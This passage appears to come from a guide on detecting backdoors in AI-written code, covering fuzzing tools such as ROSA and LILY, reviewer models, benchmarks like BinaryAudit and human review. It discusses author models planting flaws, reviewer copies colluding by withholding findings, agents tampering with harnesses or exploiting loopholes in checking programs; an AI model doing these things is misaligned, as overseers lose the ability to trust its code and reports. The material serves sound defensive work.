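The fuzzer uses each input in the queue as a starting point for getting further into the program. The AFL++ documentation recommends more than 500 runs a second and letting most jobs run for days or weeks. The fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the code under test. If the harness never calls some part of the code, the fuzzer can't test that part.

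### Guessing a secret one byte at a time

Suppose that a hidden branch opens only for one particular four-byte value:

```c
if (code == 0xdeadbeef) { unlock(); }
```

There are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A guess with three correct bytes reaches the same code as a guess with none, so the fuzzer can't tell that it is getting closer. The solution is to split the comparison while compiling the program for the test:

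```c
if (byte1 == 0xde)
  if (byte2 == 0xad)
    if (byte3 == 0xbe)
      if (byte4 == 0xef) { unlock(); }
```

Now a correct first byte makes the program run new code. The fuzzer keeps that input and goes on to the second byte. Trying every value of each byte in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 runs. At 500 runs a second, that is about two seconds, compared with 99 days to try all 4.3 billion four-byte values.

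This idealised calculation assumes that the fuzzer knows which bytes matter and works through them in order. The SWEN90006 course notes *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing* use a simpler fuzzer that changes one random byte of a four-byte input to a random value. Its chance of getting the first byte right is 1 in 1,024 per run. If it always continued from its best input, it would need about 4,096 runs on average to get all four bytes right, which would still take under ten seconds.

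According to AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, the fuzzer can also split text comparisons, but all these options are off by default, so an inspector has to switch them on. *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes a further shortcut, in which the fuzzer watches the two values in each comparison. If it submits the password "aaaa" and the program compares that with "winter-owl-42", the fuzzer can copy the second value into its next input. This works only if the password reaches the comparison more or less unchanged. AFL++ is mainly for compiled programs, so the invoice service would need a fuzzer with similar features for Python.

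### Giving the fuzzer an oracle

A fuzzer normally reports only crashes and hangs, so it will not flag a successful login even if it submits the secret password. Wysopal and Eng (2008) considered most application backdoors impossible to detect by running the program, because these backdoors depend on secret data or functions. Fuzzers have since become much better at guessing secrets, but they still need an oracle, a check that recognises when an input has triggered the backdoor.

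If the team has written rules, the harness can check them:

```python
def try_password(password):
    if password != ANNAS_PASSWORD:
        assert refused(log_in("anna", password))
```

The fuzzer treats a failed assertion like a crash. The assertion checks the same property as the random tests, which failed to find an input that violates it. A fuzzer that can work out the password should find one quickly. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) looks at using language models to add checks to existing harnesses, so that fuzzing also catches wrong results that don't cause a crash.

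Each check detects only violations of the rule written into it. To find a backdoor that breaks none of these rules, the fuzzer needs a more general sign of misbehaviour.

### How ROSA finds a backdoor

ROSA, the tool that Kokkonis and colleagues built on AFL++, looks for backdoor triggers by comparing system calls. A system call is a request a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The idea is that inputs taking similar paths through a program should lead to the same types of system call. A backdoor breaks this pattern if its trigger looks like ordinary input but makes the program do something else.

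ROSA first fuzzes the program for a short time, one minute in the main experiment, and stores every input that covers a new combination of edges. These inputs represent normal behaviour. It then fuzzes the program for much longer. For each new input, it finds the stored input with the most similar path and reports any difference between the types of system calls made in the two runs.

To measure similarity, ROSA counts the edges that one input covers and the other doesn't. The researchers give a small example of a program with four edges:

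| Input | Edges covered | Edges that differ from the new input |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 1, 2, 3, 4 | |
| Stored input A | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Stored input B | 2 | 3 |

A is closer, so ROSA compares the new input with A. The new input uses the system calls `read` and `open`, while A uses only `open`, so ROSA reports the extra `read`. If A and B had been equally close, ROSA would have reported the new input only if its calls differed from both A's and B's.

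In the altered version of sudo, the fixed password is "let_me_in". Suppose the fuzzer varies only the password. During the first minute, ROSA collects wrong passwords, and sudo prints an error message for each. Later, the fuzzer derives "let_me_in" from the comparison in the code. The path through sudo is still close to that of a wrong password, but sudo now starts a new process and runs the command, which requires different system calls from printing an error.

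ROSA reports the input and the unexpected calls, and an expert runs sudo on that input again under strace, a program that lists system calls. BINSEC, the group behind ROSA, explains that the command runs even though nobody gave the fuzzer the real password. The expert can therefore conclude that sudo has a backdoor.

If the first phase is too short, ROSA has too few examples of normal behaviour and raises more false alarms, but during a longer phase the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and store it as normal. The researchers tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, and ROSA found the backdoor in 72% of runs even with the least successful setting. With a one-minute phase, the fuzzer triggered a backdoor during that phase in about 6% of runs, but ROSA still detected it later from other inputs.

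### Results on 17 backdoors

The researchers built a public benchmark, ROSARUM, to test ROSA. Seven of its 17 backdoors are authentic. Four of these come from router software, and attackers had put the other three into releases or source code of the PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd servers. The ten synthetic ones are the sudo example and nine backdoors that a colleague planted in widely used open-source programs. The researchers searched those nine programs without knowing how the backdoors worked.

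Each backdoor got ten runs of eight hours. ROSA found all 17 at least once, in 1 hour 30 minutes on average, and left a person about seven suspicious inputs per run to check, at roughly two minutes each. These are some of the results, with those of Stringer, the static tool that searches for suspicious fixed strings:

| Program | Successful ROSA runs | Average time | Inputs to check | Stringer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
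| sudo | 10 of 10 | 8 min | 1 | missed |
| vsFTPd | 10 of 10 | 6 min | 4 | missed |
| SQLite3 | 10 of 10 | 1 h 3 min | 26 | missed |
| PHP server | 9 of 10 | 2 h 4 min | 8 | found |
| ProFTPD | 6 of 10 | 3 h 38 min | 8 | found |
| libsndfile | 7 of 10 | 5 h 5 min | 12 | found |
| Belkin router, standard seeds | 0 of 10 | | 4 | missed |
| Belkin router, special seeds | 7 of 10 | 3 h 49 min | 5 | missed |

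The claim that ROSA found everything depends on the last row. With standard seeds, the fuzzer never triggered the Belkin backdoor, which responds to a secret web address. Most runs succeeded after the researchers switched to seeds that were very short requests containing little except an address. The average of 1 hour 30 minutes leaves out the ten runs with standard seeds. An inspector can likewise write seeds for places where a trigger could easily hide, such as addresses, user names and file headers, but has to think of the right place.

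Of the 180 runs, 24 failed. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could check why. In every failed run, the fuzzer had never produced an input that set off the backdoor. Whenever it did produce one, ROSA recognised it. The weak point on this benchmark was therefore the search for triggers, not the comparison of system calls.

Stringer was almost 2,000 times faster than ROSA but found only 4 of the 17 backdoors. A person also had to check an average of 308 strings per program, 44 times as many items as with ROSA. The documentation of Strngr, a rewrite of Stringer, describes its output as a starting point for manual analysis. Stringer missed the password in sudo, so a scanner may not find flaw A even though the password is plainly visible in the code.

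### Fuzzing each change for ten minutes

ROSA is too slow to run on every change in a busy project. Three of its four creators therefore built LILY, which Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, present as a check for single changes and new releases. It fuzzes the new version of a program for ten minutes and raises an alarm if an input meets two conditions:

- The new version uses a combination of system call types that it doesn't use on any input saved from earlier fuzzing.
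- The old version doesn't use that combination on the same input.

The saved inputs show what is normal for the new version, so LILY can tolerate new features that legitimately use different calls. The old version shows whether odd behaviour was already there. The experiment ran LILY 20 times on each of 432 harmless changes and 50 harmless releases, and the two conditions together caused far fewer false alarms than either one alone:

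| Alarm if | False alarms, single changes | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
| unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| absent from the old version | 10% | 58% |
| both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Two updates to one library, libsndfile, caused 40 of the 43 false alarms on releases. To measure the detection rate, Kokkonis and colleagues planted 13 of the ROSARUM backdoors in single changes and in releases. LILY detected them in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on releases. LILY also points to the lines involved. In the vsFTPd attack, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven, which showed the server opening a command shell to the network.

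If 1 in 1,000 changes contained a backdoor like these, then out of 10,000 changes, LILY would correctly flag about 9 of the 10 with backdoors and wrongly flag about 20 others. A person could check about 29 alarms, especially with so few lines in each.

The 90% is probably too optimistic for ordinary work, because it comes from backdoors that ROSA had already triggered. The same researchers also created both tools and the benchmark. On 337 ordinary code changes, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average, mainly because the projects' harnesses didn't call the rest. Coverage was much better with newer harnesses. Somebody should read the changed lines that the fuzzer never reached, or extend the harness to cover them.

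LILY finds only backdoors that a change adds, so the LILY paper suggests checking an existing project once with ROSA before relying on LILY. It also recommends running LILY outside the developers' control. For AI-written code, this means that the model that wrote the code shouldn't be able to edit the harness, the seeds or the saved inputs. In a test, tampering with the saved inputs cut detection to 54% for changes and 46% for releases. A stricter mode that discards doubtful saved inputs restored the original detection rates, but raised false alarms to about 3% for changes and 18% for releases.

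Neither experiment tested backdoors planted by an AI model. The synthetic backdoors mostly do something drastic, such as running commands or deleting a home directory. Subtler effects may be harder to notice.

### Triggers and flaws that fuzzing misses

A fuzzer can't work out a trigger step by step if a nearly correct guess looks no different from a completely wrong one. Cryptographic checks have this property. The xz backdoor accepts only commands signed with the attacker's private key, so Kokkonis and colleagues left it out of ROSARUM. *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection* (2025) also considers fuzzing unlikely to find it and proposes monitoring the running program for violations of a stated rule. The paper's first rule covered login bypasses and failed to catch xz, which lets the attacker run commands without logging in. Monitoring a live system also raises an alarm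 only once somebody uses the backdoor. A fuzzer also can't set off triggers outside the input, such as a date, unless the harness varies them.

ROSA and LILY compare only the types of system call, so they can also miss a backdoor after triggering it. They can't distinguish reading a customer's own file from reading somebody else's. They might even miss Flaw A, because the invoice service probably reads the database and sends a reply whether a login succeeds or fails. ROSA did find several backdoors that used only common types of call, so the result is hard to predict without trying it. The password check in the harness doesn't have this problem, because it tests whether the login succeeded.

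Flaws B and C need rules for the same reason. Sending Ben one of Anna's invoices takes the same system calls as sending him his own, and the 101st download of the day looks the same as the 100th.

Some fuzzers for web services look for missing access checks without needing a written policy. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) infers who may do what from the service's "not logged in" and "not allowed" replies, and one of its oracles looks for missing authorisation checks. The tool could help catch flaw B if it can connect the refusal on the ordinary download route with the reply on the print route.

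*BACFuzz* (2025) changes request values that seem to refer to restricted data, such as an invoice number, and looks for the changed values in the service's database commands. In the invoice service, this check alone would raise a false alarm, because the correct download route also loads the invoice before it checks the owner. A fuzzer with the team's ownership rule in its harness can avoid this by checking whether Ben receives the invoice. For flaw C, each input again has to be a whole day's requests.

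## Review by a second AI model

A reviewer model is a second AI model that a team asks to find flaws in the author model's code. It can read the code, the names and the team's written rules together, so it may notice that something is missing when no scanner rule or test catches it. It can also invent flaws, or find an innocent explanation for a real one. The results depend a lot on what the team gives the reviewer and asks it to do.

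### What the reviewer model receives

The reviewer should get the change, the team's written rules and access to the rest of the repository. Early tools often sent only the change, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared this approach with letting GPT-5 search the whole repository and run code. With that access, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

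Pasting more text into the request can make a reviewer miss more. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 pull requests. Given only the change, the models found between 15% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when Kumar added the contents of the changed files, and worse again with still more context. This doesn't have to conflict with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's reviewer looked up what it needed, while Kumar's models got a fixed bundle of text, much of it probably irrelevant. Giving the reviewer search access therefore seems safer than writing a long request.

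A small experiment with planted backdoors also suggests that lookup tools and written rules help a reviewer. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) put 11 backdoors into about 500 lines of Python and used a small open model, Gemma 4 e4b, as the reviewer. The model found 6 of the 11 in ordinary code and 9 when it could look up the documentation of any function. It also found 9 without this tool when the code had strict types and each rule stood next to the code it governed. With both, it found 10. The gain was clearest on three backdoors that broke project-wide rules, all of which the model missed when the rules were in a separate document and it had no lookup tool.

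Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and 11 backdoors is a very small sample. As with generated tests, the rules should come from the team, not from the model that wrote the code.

### Why the author's explanation comes later

An author model usually submits a description with its change, such as "adds a print route that reuses the existing download code". The reviewer shouldn't see the description at first, because statements about code can change a model's verdict even when the code stays the same.

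In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how the wording of a request affects code review by giving eight models the same functions with different introductions. One introduction emphasised that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly, and another that missing a flaw could lead to a security breach. On C and C++ code, the share of vulnerable functions that the models found was on average 25 percentage points lower with the first introduction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 points fewer when told that an automated analysis had marked the code safe than when told it had marked the code vulnerable, while GPT 5.2 found 9 points more. Praise for the programmer also changed the results, and the effect was about twice as large for flaws that take reasoning to find as for those with a recognisable pattern.

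The introductions mostly changed how readily the models flagged code as vulnerable, without making them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. In the tests that varied the programmer's reputation, precision on C and C++ stayed between 49% and 55%. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would have done about as well. The models saw each function in isolation and could explain their verdict in at most ten words. A reviewer that can search the repository and test its suspicions may be less influenced by an introduction.

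Code comments pose the same problem because the author model writes them too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one experiment in which removing unverifiable comments protected reviewers better than telling them to distrust comments. It also cites an experiment with 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on the strongest models. Removing comments for the first review takes almost no effort, so it is a reasonable precaution.

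Once the reviewer's first findings are recorded, the team can show it the comments and the description. This context may clear up misunderstandings, for example by explaining that a delay exists because an outside service limits requests. If the reviewer drops a finding only because the author model wrote that the code is safe, a person should check the finding.

### What to ask for

A general question such as "Is this code safe?" invites a general answer. A more useful request for the invoice service could look like this, with the team's three rules above it:

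```text
Find every way in which this change could break a rule
or give someone access they should not have.
For each finding, give:
- the file and line
- who could trigger it, how, and what they would gain
- the rule it breaks, or "none"
- a suspicion score from 0 (harmless) to 10 (certainly a flaw)
- a script that demonstrates it on the test copy,
  or the reason why you could not write one
```

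The location lets a person go straight to the code. The consequence separates a real flaw from a complaint about style, and it often exposes an invented flaw, because the reviewer can't name anyone who would gain from it. The score ranks the findings, but it isn't a probability. To learn what a 7 means, a team has to test the reviewer on changes with known flaws and check how many of the findings it scored 7 were real.

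Several narrow questions may work better than one broad one. Winninger's reviewer went through one function at a time and answered a separate question on each pass:

- Does the function do what its name and description say?
- Are its inputs and outputs as narrow as they should be, and does it always return what it declares?
- Does it do anything that its description doesn't mention, such as writing a file?
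- Does it respect every rule that applies to this part of the program?

In the last pass, the reviewing model looked for anything malicious. In an earlier version that used a single broad question, the small model found 4 of 8 backdoors in the well-documented code and 5 of 8 in the ordinary code. The documentation helped only after the questions changed.

### A single reading or an agent that runs code

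The cheapest way to have a second model review code is to ask it once and use its first answer. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a method in which the model criticises its own review and then revises it, using 174 real pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. Self-criticism found more of the defects with all four models tested, by 3 to 13 percentage points, and also raised the share of comments that were useful.

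An agent that can run code has an advantage over one that can only read it, because it can test its suspicions. When many people have already read a program, running it can also be more useful than reading it again. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an agent searching for dangerous bugs in zlib, a compression library that experts have examined for decades. The agent decided that more reading would be a poor use of its effort and built fuzzing tools instead. Earlier models given the same task tended to read the code and report whatever looked suspicious.

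An agent chooses where to look, so it may never open the file with the flaw. PentesterLab (2026), a training company for security testers, summarises a test on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network-management program. An autonomous agent ran for almost 12 hours and missed the flaw. Strong commercial models found it only some of the time. A model running on the tester's own computer found it every time, because a simple program made it go through the repository file by file. This is one flaw in one program, but it suggests combining a file-by-file pass with an agent. A simple loop should give the reviewer every changed function once, and an agent can then investigate the suspicious ones. The team should use the agent's logs to check which files it opened, since its own summary may be wrong.

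### Choosing the reviewer model

Having the model that wrote the code review it in the same conversation is the easiest option to set up, but also the worst. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and other actions, sometimes in a fresh conversation and sometimes right after producing them. The models were more lenient right after producing them. In one setting, they became five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the repository. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce this leniency.

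The researchers also measured how well the ratings separated correct patches from wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ratings would score 0.5 and perfect ratings 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated a patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous message, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same message. The leniency raised ratings most for wrong patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

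The bias arose when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code was not enough to cause the bias. Reviewing the code in a fresh conversation therefore removes most of it, even with the same model. The bias was also much weaker on code by other models or people, so a team that tests its reviewer only on a fixed set of examples that the model didn't write will overestimate how well the model reviews its own work.

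Even in a fresh conversation, a model may favour code in its own style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to short exercises and found that much of their apparent preference for their own code was a preference for documentation. When only one solution had a descriptive comment at the top, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 84% of the time. After the researchers removed such surface differences, the models showed no significant preference for their own code. Choosing between solutions isn't the same as searching for flaws, but this is another reason to remove the comments and standardise the layout before the first review.

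None of this helps if the author model inserted the flaw deliberately. A copy of the model might share its aims and choose not to report the flaw. Khullar and colleagues treat such collusion as a hypothesis from earlier work and note that the leniency they measured probably has a different cause. In either case, the team would receive a favorable review of a bad change.

A model from another company is less likely to share the author model's aims, although repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI models showed that different companies' models can still make the same mistakes. A trusted model is the more cautious choice. It is usually older or smaller, so it is less able to recognise what the author model is doing and play along. Ideally, the team runs it on its own machines, has no reason to think it was trained on the author model's output, and has tested it on code with known flaws.

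The price of caution is a weaker reviewer. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found more defects than both of the open models they tried, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. Suppose that a strong reviewer finds a share s of planted flaws when it reports honestly, that it keeps quiet about a share c of those it recognises, and that a trusted model finds a share t. The strong reviewer is the better single choice only if

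s × (1 − c) > t.

Suppose a strong reviewer recognises 60% of flaws and a trusted one catches 30% (both figures are invented). The strong reviewer will report fewer flaws than the trusted one if it withholds more than half of those it recognises. Nobody has a good estimate of the share a current model would withhold, so a team that can afford two reviews should use a strong model to look mainly for mistakes and a trusted one to look for planted flaws. The two should work separately, and neither should be able to withdraw the other's findings.

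### CriticGPT and what replaced it

The first widely noticed reviewer of this kind was CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, started from a model of the GPT-4 family and trained it to write critiques of code from ChatGPT. For training, they needed code with flaws whose location they knew, and they got it by paying people to insert bugs:

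1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written and added a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had found it in a review.
3. The contractor ran an AI critic on the altered code, and was supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.
4. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the next critic.

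The critics did much worse without the inserted bugs. The researchers suspected that people agree less about which critique is better if they don't know what there is to find.

On a separate set of inserted bugs, CriticGPT found substantially more than contractors who reviewed the same code for a median of about 50 minutes. ChatGPT without the special training also found more than the contractors. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms.

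The inserted bugs resemble planted flaws more than most test material does, because a person added them on purpose and checked that a critic sometimes missed them. But the contractors were trying to produce training data, not a working backdoor. The programs were also short, and the critic couldn't open other files or run anything.

OpenAI's later reviewer, part of its coding product Codex, removes these last two limits. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer searches the repository, runs code and has special training to avoid unimportant comments. They want it to report a finding only if the expected benefit is above zero:

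p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0.

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is what an early correction saves, V is the cost of checking the finding and F is the extra harm of a false alarm, such as lost trust. Solving for p gives

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose V and F are ten minutes of work each. For an ordinary bug that would cause two hours of work later, the reviewer should report a finding if it is at least 15% likely to be right. For a backdoor that would cause 200 hours of work, the threshold drops below 0.2%. OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, which makes sense for everyday mistakes. A team worried about planted flaws should lower the threshold for findings about logins, permissions and payments. Trębacz and colleagues say written instructions in the repository can do this.

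### AI reviewers in everyday use

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish favourable figures about them. According to Trębacz and colleagues, programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of comments from the company's reviewer. By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. The same underlying model both writes and reviews code, and OpenAI watches for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks by comparing how often comments lead to a change. The rate is 46% on code written entirely by Codex and 53% on code written by people. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, but admits that no clean measurement exists. In another test, giving the reviewer less time to think reduced the share of known issues it found faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

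Anthropic runs several agents in parallel to review each change, then has agents verify the findings to remove false alarms. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that Anthropic engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the system. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. The system caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem themselves.

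These figures come from the makers, and none of them is a detection rate. "Less than 1% marked incorrect" doesn't quite measure precision either, because an engineer who ignores a wrong comment doesn't mark it. An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still have a very low detection rate. When Pereira and colleagues at the cloud-software company Nutanix tested Google's Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests, 78% of its comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

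The best systems in that test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with self-criticism, found about a third of the defects. All the defects had got into real projects despite whatever review those projects did. The test doesn't count other bugs found in the same change, and AI models decided whether a comment matched the known defect. One of these judges agreed with the majority of three human experts on 72% of 60 comments, while agreement between pairs of the experts ranged from 48% to 75%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead measured how often AI tools raised the same issues as human reviewers. Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent raised about 40% of those issues.

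All these tests used accidental defects. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested AI reviewers on deliberately planted ones. The reviewers detected 50% to 60% of them when they reviewed one change at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed 24 changes together. Small, separate reviews are therefore worth the extra cost, even if somebody also reads the combined result.

### BinaryAudit

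BinaryAudit, by the software company Quesma, is the most direct public test of whether AI models can find backdoors. It is harder than ordinary code review because the models get the compiled program instead of the source code, and compiling removes most of the names and structure that make code readable. A team might be in this position if a supplier delivers only a compiled program, or if the team suspects that somebody tampered with a build.

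For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors by hand to open-source server programs, including the web server lighttpd, the network server dnsmasq, the remote-login server Dropbear and the load balancer Sozu. The backdoors were not very sophisticated, and the researchers believe a skilled person could find them fairly easily. Each AI agent could use Ghidra and Radare2, free tools that translate machine code into something closer to source code. To pass a typical task, the agent had to report that a backdoor existed and give the address of the function that contained it. Other tasks used clean programs to measure false alarms.

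These are some of the detection results from the ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which covers 26 models and settings:

| Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, standard effort | 9% |
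| GPT-5.4, standard effort | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview raised a false alarm on 17% of its attempts with clean programs, and GPT-5.2 Codex at highest effort raised none. The false alarm rate across the models in the first round of tests was 28%. If 1 program in 1,000 had a backdoor, a reviewer with Gemini's rates would raise about 350 alarms for every real backdoor it found. GPT-5.2 Codex looks far more practical, although its detection rate was three percentage points lower than Gemini's.

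In one successful search, Claude Opus 4.5 took less than five minutes to find a backdoor that the researchers had added to lighttpd. The backdoor ran any command sent in an undocumented field of a web request. Claude first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions that each library used and noticed one that runs commands. It traced this function to the code that called it, translated that code into readable form and saw that the command came from the request.

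In dnsmasq, the backdoor ran commands from a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it started a command shell, but assumed this was dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It moved on without ever checking where the command came from, which would have shown that anyone on the network could supply it. Reviewers of source code can make the same mistake, so it helps to ask them who controls the data at each dangerous call and to require an answer that names the line where the data enters.

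Other findings were invented. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server would run any command passed in the setting that controls how long answers are cached. The source code reads this setting as a number and never runs it.

The test has only 33 tasks. At least 12 of them use clean programs or only test whether a model can operate the tools, so at most 21 contain a backdoor. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4* lists three runs per task. If the other models also had three, the difference between 49% and 46% is about two runs. The perfect score on clean programs is also uncertain because the sample is small. With 24 independent runs and no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 12%.

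The ranking doesn't show steady progress either. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, after the three leaders, and did much worse. It passed nearly all the tasks with clean programs, so its low score comes from missed backdoors. Effort also matters a great deal, as the two rows for GPT-5.2 Codex show. The strongest models of autumn 2026 may do much better, but a team can't assume a newer model is a better reviewer without trying it.

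### Requiring a working demonstration

Because models invent flaws, a team can require the reviewer to supply an input or a script that triggers the flaw on a test copy of the software, and have an ordinary program check the result. Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* describes how XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, does this. The check is needed even when the agent can run commands. One agent mistook its own password file for a server's because of a misplaced quotation mark.

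One method uses a canary, a long random string that the tester puts somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to read, such as another customer's private data. If the agent can produce the string, it must have gained access, because nobody could guess it. Other checks repeat the attack. To prove an SQL injection, for example, the agent has to supply one request that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. The checking program sends both and measures the response times.

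XBOW ran agents with such checks on thousands of public web applications and had reported 174 vulnerabilities by the time of the talk. The checks need careful design because models exploit loopholes. In one case, the checking program accepted a message that any script could have printed, and the agent simply printed it. Canaries are fairly resistant to this kind of cheating. The team should keep the checking program and the canaries where the reviewer can't read or change them.

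A second model that tries to disprove findings is a weaker substitute. PentesterLab reports that one bug-hunting agent's share of false findings fell from about 80% to about 60% after its makers added such a model. Anthropic states in *Find bugs with ultrareview* that its most thorough review independently reproduces and verifies every finding before reporting it, but this is the company's own description, not a measurement.

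A successful demonstration proves that the program behaves as the reviewer claims, but not that the behaviour is wrong. Dolan-Gavitt mentions software for home storage devices that deliberately lets users read any file. The team has to settle such cases in its rules.

Failure to produce a demonstration proves much less, and a team that closes every unproven finding will dismiss some real flaws. The test copy may lack the condition that triggers the flaw, such as a date, a setting of the live service or, as with xz, a private key that only the attacker has. The damage may also be hard to see in a single run, for example if random numbers are slightly predictable. Dolan-Gavitt says two other kinds of flaw are hard to check automatically: those that let a user request someone else's data by its number, such as flaw B, and errors in a program's business rules, such as flaw C.

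A strict check also wrongly rejects more real flaws than a loose one. Suppose the reviewer claims an attacker can read files on the server. If the reviewer only has to retrieve one well-known file as proof, the check is easy to pass, even by mistake. Requiring a script that can read any file on request prevents those mistakes, but it also rejects real flaws that expose only some files.

Suppose a reviewer reports 100 findings, of which 20 are real, and can demonstrate 14 of the real ones. Those 14 can go straight to a programmer. Only 6 of the other 86 are real, but closing all 86 would throw away 30% of the real flaws. A person can use the suspicion score and the affected part of the program to choose which of the 86 to read first. A planted flaw is more likely than an accidental one to be among the 86 if its author made it hard to trigger.

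### The three flaws in the sample program

No published test covers the invoice service, but it is possible to work out what a reviewer would need for each flaw:

| Flaw | What the change alone shows | What else the reviewer needs | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed password | a comparison with a fixed string | nothing | log in as Anna with that string |
| B, missing ownership check | a short, tidy print route | the ordinary download route or the ownership rule | log in as Ben and fetch a canary from Anna's invoice |
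| C, 101st download | a normal comparison | the rule about the limit, and what `downloads_today` counts | make 101 downloads in a day |

Almost any current model should notice flaw A in the source code, but it may accept an excuse for the flaw, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with dnsmasq. A comment that calls the string a test login would be such an excuse, so the first review should use code with the comments removed. Under the rule that only the customer's own password works, the string is a flaw whatever its purpose.

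For flaw B, access to the repository matters most. If the change adds only the print route, a reviewer that reads only the change sees two ordinary lines. If it also reads `download_invoice`, it can see that this route checks the owner and the print route doesn't, even without a written rule. But it might assume that somebody left the check out on purpose, perhaps because only staff print invoices. The written ownership rule excludes that explanation. Once the team has put a canary in Anna's invoice, the flaw can be detected automatically, although such flaws are generally hard to check for. XBOW's agents used canaries that people had placed by hand to find a real permission flaw in Redmine, a project-management program.

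Flaw C requires the most knowledge to catch. The reviewer has to read `downloads_today`, see that it counts only completed downloads, and compare that with the rule that the service refuses the 101st download. A reviewer that sees only the constant `DAILY_LIMIT = 100` can at most report that the boundary is unclear. The reviewer should also be asked to report such doubts, with a low suspicion score, because a test with 101 downloads settles this one in seconds.

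## Review by people

Many companies still require a person to approve AI-written code before merging it. That person also has to decide whether the reviewer model's doubtful findings are real. In experiments, people reviewing code missed a large share of the security flaws, but they found many more when researchers asked them to look for security problems.

### How often reviewers find security flaws

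In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years, review a Java code change for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention security at first. Each participant got one of two versions, neither of which checked the user's input properly. One version put the user's text straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

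After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. Anyone who had missed it could look again:

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 more | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 more | 45 (68%) |

Checking the input before using it would have fixed either flaw. But security textbooks cover SQL injection, and many participants said they found it because it is common and easy to notice. They had to work out for themselves what a user could do with the unchecked number. Some participants who missed that flaw had found an ordinary bug, also inserted by the researchers, and mistook it for the vulnerability.

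In the sample program, flaw A is closest to SQL injection, because a fixed password in a login function is a well-known mistake. Flaws B and C are more like the unchecked number, because every line looks normal and the reviewer has to ask what a customer could do that the team doesn't want. People would probably miss B and C more often than A, although nobody has tested this.

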